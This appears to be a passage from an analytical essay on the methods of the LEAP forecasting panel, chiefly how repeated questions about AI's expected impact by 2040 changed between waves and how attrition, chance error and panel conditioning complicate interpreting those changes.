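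The new wording does not show what respondents personally believe about AI either, because their answers still depend on how much they trust the panel. Karger and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary of the results that economists "think there is a 14% chance" of AI progress most closely matching the rapid scenario. This is a milder form of the shortcut that FRI had to correct in the LEAP launch paper.

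### What agreement between the surveys is worth

The two surveys produced similar economic forecasts, which makes it less likely that LEAP's results depend on which economists it recruited. Most of the economists in the second sample were based in Europe, and most studied growth and technology in general rather than AI. The researchers also weighted them differently. If LEAP had recruited economists with unusual views about how rapid AI progress would affect employment or inequality, the second survey's forecasts would probably have been noticeably different.

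The two surveys were not independent. Karger, Murphy, Rosenberg, Tetlock and Mayland co-wrote both papers, and Open Philanthropy funded both projects. The organisers found AI company staff through the same kinds of rankings, and the scenario descriptions are nearly identical. If including household robots in the slow scenario raised people's expectations, as Yarrow Bouchard suspected, it could have done so in both samples.

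Karger and colleagues also told respondents, just below the scenario descriptions, that in LEAP's preliminary results the average expert expected 29.8% of panelists to choose "slow", 47.9% "moderate" and 22.3% "rapid". The economists' average of 47% for "moderate" therefore only weakly confirms LEAP's figure, since some of them may have started from it. Their answers for "slow" and "rapid" are more informative because they differ from the figures shown.

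Both surveys also depend on volunteers. The blogger Bayesian Investor suspects that the AI company employees who took part were those who had seen the least impact from AI, because the others were too busy. Only 30 finished, out of about 2,200 names on the invitation lists. The blogger's own forecast is unusually high, at 32% growth a year from 2030 to 2050, so low forecasts from AI company staff are not in themselves evidence of bias. But it is reasonable to worry about who had time for an eight-hour survey, and LEAP has a milder version of this problem. If busy employees at leading labs expect faster change and avoid both surveys, the two results will agree and both will be too low.

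The forecasts for growth to 2030 show how hard it is to detect a shared bias. Economists in both surveys gave a median of 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2%. The economists may have taken better account of AI, or economists who agree to answer long surveys about AI may be more optimistic than their colleagues. The superforecasters and the public gave almost the same figure, so the explanation may have nothing to do with economists. Respondents to the economists' survey saw a chart of past growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the latest five years, and many of them may have stayed close to that figure.

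## Asking the same people again: AI's expected impact by 2040

Two samples of economists made similar forecasts, but comparing them could not show whether anyone had changed their mind. FRI first tested this in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, by repeating a Wave 1 question about how large AI's impact on society would be by the end of 2040, compared with that of past technologies. Murphy and colleagues had planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, so FRI repeated this one slightly early, after nine months.

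### From windscreen wipers to the rise of humans

FRI took its measure from *On the Edge* (2024), a book by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver's *Technological Richter Scale* ranks technologies by their impact, much as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes. It is roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the impact instead of adding a fixed amount. Panelists divided 100% among six levels:

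| Level | Name | FRI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

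FRI said it would never resolve this question, because the answer is subjective. It was still reasonable to repeat the question, since researchers can measure changes in the forecasts without knowing the right answer. But nobody will ever learn whether those changes made the forecasts better or worse, and FRI cannot use accuracy prizes to encourage careful answers.

In Wave 1, panelists disagreed even about AI's current level. Many with high forecasts thought it had reached Level 7, and some argued for Level 8 because AI was already affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education. Those with low forecasts often put it at Level 5 or 6, and one compared it to "a super-Google search". The low forecasters also expected bottlenecks to slow AI's effects. One said that a blockage in the Suez Canal costs more when world shipping grows, and expected AI to expose thousands of similar weak points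 in the economy. Another noted that computers had taken about 25 years to change people's lives.

A panelist could therefore move up the scale by deciding that today's systems are more like electricity than social media, without changing what they expect AI to do. FRI's question about "net impact" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects enormous benefits and equally enormous harms might choose a high level because society will be transformed, or a low one because the two cancel out.

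The scale also does not show whether people expect the impact to be good, so a panelist who moves from Level 8 to Level 9 may have become more hopeful or more worried. Wave 8 covered this in a separate question about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected the effect to be somewhat or very positive. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

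### Turning six probabilities into one number

To compare a panelist's two answers, FRI reduces each set of six probabilities to one number, the *expected level*. FRI's post on the wave gives no formula, but the standard calculation multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results:

**expected level = 5p₅ + 6p₆ + 7p₇ + 8p₈ + 9p₉ + 10p₁₀**

A panelist who gives 30% to Level 7, 40% to Level 8, 20% to Level 9 and 10% to Level 10 has an expected level of 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 8.1. Moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, or 10 points up two levels, raises the expected level by 0.2.

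The expected level doesn't show how unsure a panelist is. A panelist who is certain of Level 8 has an expected level of 8, and so does one who gives a 50% chance to Level 6 and a 50% chance to Level 10, where AI matters as much as the rise of humans. If each level stood for ten times the impact of the one below, the second panelist's average impact would be about 50 times the first's. FRI gives no such multiplier, but on any logarithmic scale, averaging the levels makes a small chance of an extreme outcome look less important than it is.

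### How the matched answers changed

In all, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both waves. Their average expected levels, and those of the members of the public who also answered twice, were:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In the summer of 2025, superforecasters were about midway between the experts and the public, 0.36 from the experts and 0.32 from the public. By the following spring, superforecasters had moved about twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between them to 0.17. The public had hardly moved, so its gap with superforecasters doubled to 0.64.

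These averages hide large changes by some participants in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those shares refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made the larger upward moves and 29 the larger downward ones. A survey with a fresh sample each time would have shown only the small net rise.

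The people who made large moves probably do not account for the whole rise. If those who stayed within one level did not change on average, and everyone in the 11% fell by only just over one level, the 15% would have had to rise by about two levels each, from credit cards to agriculture, to raise the overall average by 0.20. It seems more likely that many of those who stayed within one level also rose slightly.

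FRI also looked at which level each person considered most likely. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in Wave 1 (38%) to "technology of the century" in Wave 8 (43%).

An increase of 15 percentage points is compatible with an increase of only 0.20 levels because a tiny revision can change someone's top choice. If a panelist assigns 36% to Level 7 and 34% to Level 8, then swaps the two figures, their top choice changes but their expected level rises by only 0.02. The 15-point increase is also a net figure. At least 15 in every 100 experts must have switched to "technology of the century", and if five others abandoned it, 20 must have switched to it. Some of those 20 may have come down from Level 9 or 10.

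### What the full sample adds

FRI also published average probabilities for everyone who answered each wave, whether or not they answered both. Combining the figures in the launch paper and the Wave 8 post gives this comparison for experts:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Wave 1 | Wave 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 37% | 30% |
| Level 8 | 31% | 35% |
| Level 9 or above | 32% | 35% |

The probability of Level 9 or above rose by only three points. In its summary, FRI emphasizes the shift towards the higher levels, "more akin to" agriculture, but slightly more of the probability that left the bottom of the scale went to Level 8 than to Level 9 or above. The clearest change is that experts came to see AI as less likely to end up on a par with credit cards or social media.

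This modest change would not by itself prove that anybody had changed their mind. If 50 people in a panel of 100 have an expected level of 8.5 and the other 50 have one of 7.5, the average is 8.0. Now suppose 20 people from the lower group leave before the next wave. The remaining 80 give the same answers as before, but their average is (50 × 8.5 + 30 × 7.5) / 80 = 8.125. Someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that the panel now expected more of AI.

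Departures can also hide a real change. If 20 people leave the higher group instead, the average of those who remain is 7.875. If everyone who remains then raises their expected level by 0.125, the average returns to 8.0 and the published figure is unchanged.

Matching people's answers removes this problem for those who stay. In general, the change in the full sample's average is the sum of three parts:

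- the average change among people who answered both times
- the newcomers' share of the later sample, multiplied by how far their average is above that of the people who stayed
- the leavers' share of the earlier sample, multiplied by how far their average was below that of the people who stayed

In the first example, nobody changed their answer and nobody joined. The people who left were a fifth of the original sample, and their average was 0.625 below that of the people who stayed (7.5 compared with 8.125). The third part is therefore 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125, which is the entire increase.

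FRI has published the first part for LEAP, and it is positive for all three groups. If FRI also published the average expected level for each full sample, readers could work out how much changes in membership had raised or lowered that average.

### Earlier surveys of AI researchers

Even a large change between surveys can be hard to interpret without matched answers from the same people. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 and combined the answers to forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second.

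OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and some researchers very likely changed their minds, but the sample changed too. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, recruited from authors at two machine-learning conferences, while the 2023 survey had 2,778, recruited from authors at six conferences and journals. Comparing only authors from the two original conferences would remove one difference between the samples. It would not show whether researchers who expected rapid progress had become more eager to answer surveys about it, or whether a minority of respondents had changed their forecasts by several decades while the rest had kept theirs the same.

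Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2022) came closer to LEAP's method in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In late 2019, they recontacted people who had answered Grace's 2016 survey and also recruited new respondents. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same as the earlier survey's 2061. The new recruits had similar views to the people who had answered in 2016, which makes it less likely that a change in who answered hid a change in opinion.

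Both this study and the 2022 survey, which also matched some respondents to their earlier answers, had to rely on people who had agreed to one survey and happened to reply to another years later. LEAP's members signed up to answer repeatedly, so FRI can choose when to ask again and can do so after months instead of years. LEAP still faces the difficulties that affect every panel.

### Who left

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2 and by 4% between Waves 2 and 3, but these percentages appear to cover all respondents, including the public. The paper also breaks down the later fall by group, from 1.7% for economists to 7.2% for policy researchers. Applying these percentages to each group's size in Wave 2 implies that LEAP lost 14 of its 277 experts, or 5%. The fall is 4% only if the superforecasters and the public are included.

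The 23% figure has the same problem. A 23% fall to 277 completions would mean that about 360 experts completed Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. Completions among experts therefore fell by at most about 18%. Either way, most of the early losses came after the first survey, when people had discovered how much work it involved.

Dropout by Wave 8 was moderate for such a demanding project. At most 339 experts and 60 superforecasters completed Wave 1, so the 264 people who also completed Wave 8 are at least 66% of the original group. For comparison, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out of FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

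The matched results describe only the people who stayed. If a third of the original experts left and their views did not change, the average for the original group would have risen by 0.13 instead of 0.20. To cancel the rise, those who left would have had to lower their expected level by an average of 0.40. That is possible if people who became disillusioned with AI also lost interest in forecasting it, but the link between the two would have to be quite strong.

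Evidence from a much older panel is fairly reassuring. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed American families since 1968, and by 1989 it had lost about half of its original members. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (John Fitzgerald, Peter Gottschalk and Robert Moffitt, 1998) found that poorer people and those with unstable earnings were more likely to leave. The remaining sample still represented the population reasonably well, partly because many of the differences between those who left and those who stayed faded with time.

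However, a panelist who decides that AI is overhyped may well tire of monthly questions about it, whereas a family that loses its income has no particular reason to object to a survey about income. FRI plans to monitor attrition and could start by comparing the Wave 1 answers of panelists who left with those of panelists who stayed. This would show whether those who left were more sceptical from the start, but not whether they became sceptical later.

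### Answers that vary by chance

People do not always give the same answer twice, even when their views have not changed. Philip Converse studied this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business. The 1960 answers correlated about as strongly with those from 1956 as with those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation with 1958 should have been stronger. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views while many of the others were answering almost at random.

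LEAP's experts know far more about AI than most voters knew about housing policy, and they have to explain their answers. But few people have a settled view on whether AI will resemble electricity or agriculture, and few would remember exactly how they split 100% among six levels nine months earlier.

Chance could explain some of the movement. Suppose nobody changed their mind, but each answer included a random error with a standard deviation of *σ* levels. The difference between a person's two answers would then have a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*. If *σ* were 0.63, that would be 0.89, and about 26% of people would move by more than one level, the same as the combined share of large moves in LEAP. An error of 0.63 is big, equivalent to moving about 30 percentage points of probability two levels up or down, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. But some of the 69 people who seem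 to have changed their minds dramatically probably didn't change them that much.

Random errors affect the averages much less because they mostly cancel out. At most 60 of the 264 matched respondents are superforecasters, so at least 204 are experts. With a standard deviation of 0.89, the standard error of the experts' average change would be 0.89/√204, or about 0.06. Their rise of 0.20 is more than three times as large. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is also more than three times its standard error if about 50 or 60 of them answered twice. FRI's weights would make the experts' figure less precise, but chance alone probably cannot explain either rise.

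Chance can also create misleading patterns in individuals' answers. Someone whose first answer was unusually low, perhaps after reading a pessimistic article that morning, will tend to give a more typical answer the next time, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The ends of the scale have a similar effect, since nobody who starts above Level 9 can rise by more than one level. If the most sceptical panelists in Wave 1 rise the most, that won't necessarily mean events persuaded them.

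FRI could measure the random part directly by asking a small, randomly chosen group the same question twice within a couple of weeks. AI would change little in that time, so most of the differences between people's two answers would be noise. FRI could then subtract that variation from the variation over nine months and estimate how many people had really changed their minds.

### How taking part changes people

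Before Wave 8, panelists who had completed every wave had answered at least 35 forecasting questions and explained their answers. They had also read FRI's background material on topics ranging from data centres to robots. That experience may have changed their views about AI, an effect survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. If so, the panel is gradually becoming less like the people it is supposed to represent.

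The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a similar survey about inflation, the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which questions the same households every month for up to a year. Gwangmin Kim and Carola Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, found that people who had taken it repeatedly expected lower inflation and were less uncertain about it than when they first took the survey. Being asked about inflation seems to have prompted them to learn more about it. A researcher who followed only those households might conclude that the public was becoming less worried about prices.

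LEAP's experts should have less to learn about AI than households have about inflation, but they also learn about one another's views from the published results. Murphy and colleagues say panelists will also see how accurate their own earlier forecasts were, so they can adjust. After FRI published the experts' Wave 1 answers to the Richter scale question in November 2025, the superforecasters, who had given lower answers, moved most of the way towards the experts' position. They may have been responding to the same news as everyone else, or thought the experts knew something they did not.

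Members of the public took the same surveys, but their average hardly changed, so taking part does not automatically make people expect more from AI. But they may have paid less attention, since they spend about a third as long on each survey as superforecasters do.

The New York Fed's survey is also a model for a better test. New households join every month, so researchers can compare newcomers with experienced members who answer at the same time. FRI could do something similar by recruiting a new group of experts and asking them the Richter scale question alongside the existing panel. If it randomly chose some recruits to start a year later than the others, any difference between the two groups' answers would come from the effect of taking part, chance, or differences in who dropped out.

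### Why people changed their minds

Even if both average rises are real and not an effect of taking part in the panel, the matched answers cannot show what caused them. Over nine months, panelists had seen better AI models, new products, investment and political argument, all at once. They explain their forecasts in both waves, so FRI can check whether someone who wrote about bottlenecks in 2025 still mentioned them in 2026. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and a new argument may be a justification for a view they had already reached.

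The panelists may have revised their forecasts because AI progressed faster than they had expected. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, which fits the superforecasters' large revision but not the public's tiny one. Underestimating AI does not seem to be enough to change someone's forecast, perhaps because people first have to notice that they were wrong. Or the public may have noticed but decided that better scores on difficult tests would not matter much to society.

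FRI has the data for a sharper test of whether METR's result for the Mythos model, which came out three days before Wave 8 closed, affected forecasts. It could compare the change since Wave 1 among people who answered before the result with the change among those who answered afterwards. Using changes instead of levels would allow for the possibility that late responders had always been more sceptical. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who answer at the last minute may also react differently to news, and three days may not be long enough for many to have heard about the result.

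Even though FRI will never resolve the question, asking it repeatedly over a longer period could show whether panelists react too slowly to evidence. Forecasters who make good use of what they know should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down. If they expect to raise a forecast next year, they already have a reason to raise it now. A single upward revision is consistent with good judgement, because AI may have surprised everyone. But if the same people raised their expected level every year for several years, they would probably have been too cautious each time.

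Such a test needs a fixed date, like the end of 2040 in the Richter scale question. The Wave 8 question about AI's effect on the United States covers "the next 20 years". If FRI repeats it in 2027, the period will end a year later than it did in Wave 8, so panelists could give a different answer without having changed their minds about any particular year.

### Which questions FRI could repeat next

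Wave 9 followed a few weeks later, but the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) highlights from it do not compare any forecasts with earlier ones. LEAP's February 2026 wave had also asked about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios again, but FRI may have changed the wording. The Richter scale question is therefore the only clear case of a repeated question with published matched results.

Murphy and colleagues name the Millennium Prize question as a candidate for repetition, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made it particularly useful to repeat. The probabilities panelists give for 2030 should rise sharply, unless they read the rules strictly or doubt that AI's contribution will qualify. FRI could also check whether panelists who raise their forecasts about mathematics raise the level of impact they expect by 2040, which would be more interesting. Those who do probably see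 mathematical ability as a sign of AI's wider impact, while those who don't may think that bottlenecks elsewhere will matter more than AI's mathematical ability.

Only a panel can answer that question, which also bears on a problem from FRI's earlier projects. Murphy and colleagues report that debate in those projects did little to settle disagreements about extreme risks from AI. They hope to find *cruxes*, near-term questions on which opposing camps make very different forecasts, because the outcomes might bring the camps closer together. To find out whether that happens, FRI will have to ask the same people about the long-term issue before and after the outcome of a crux is known.
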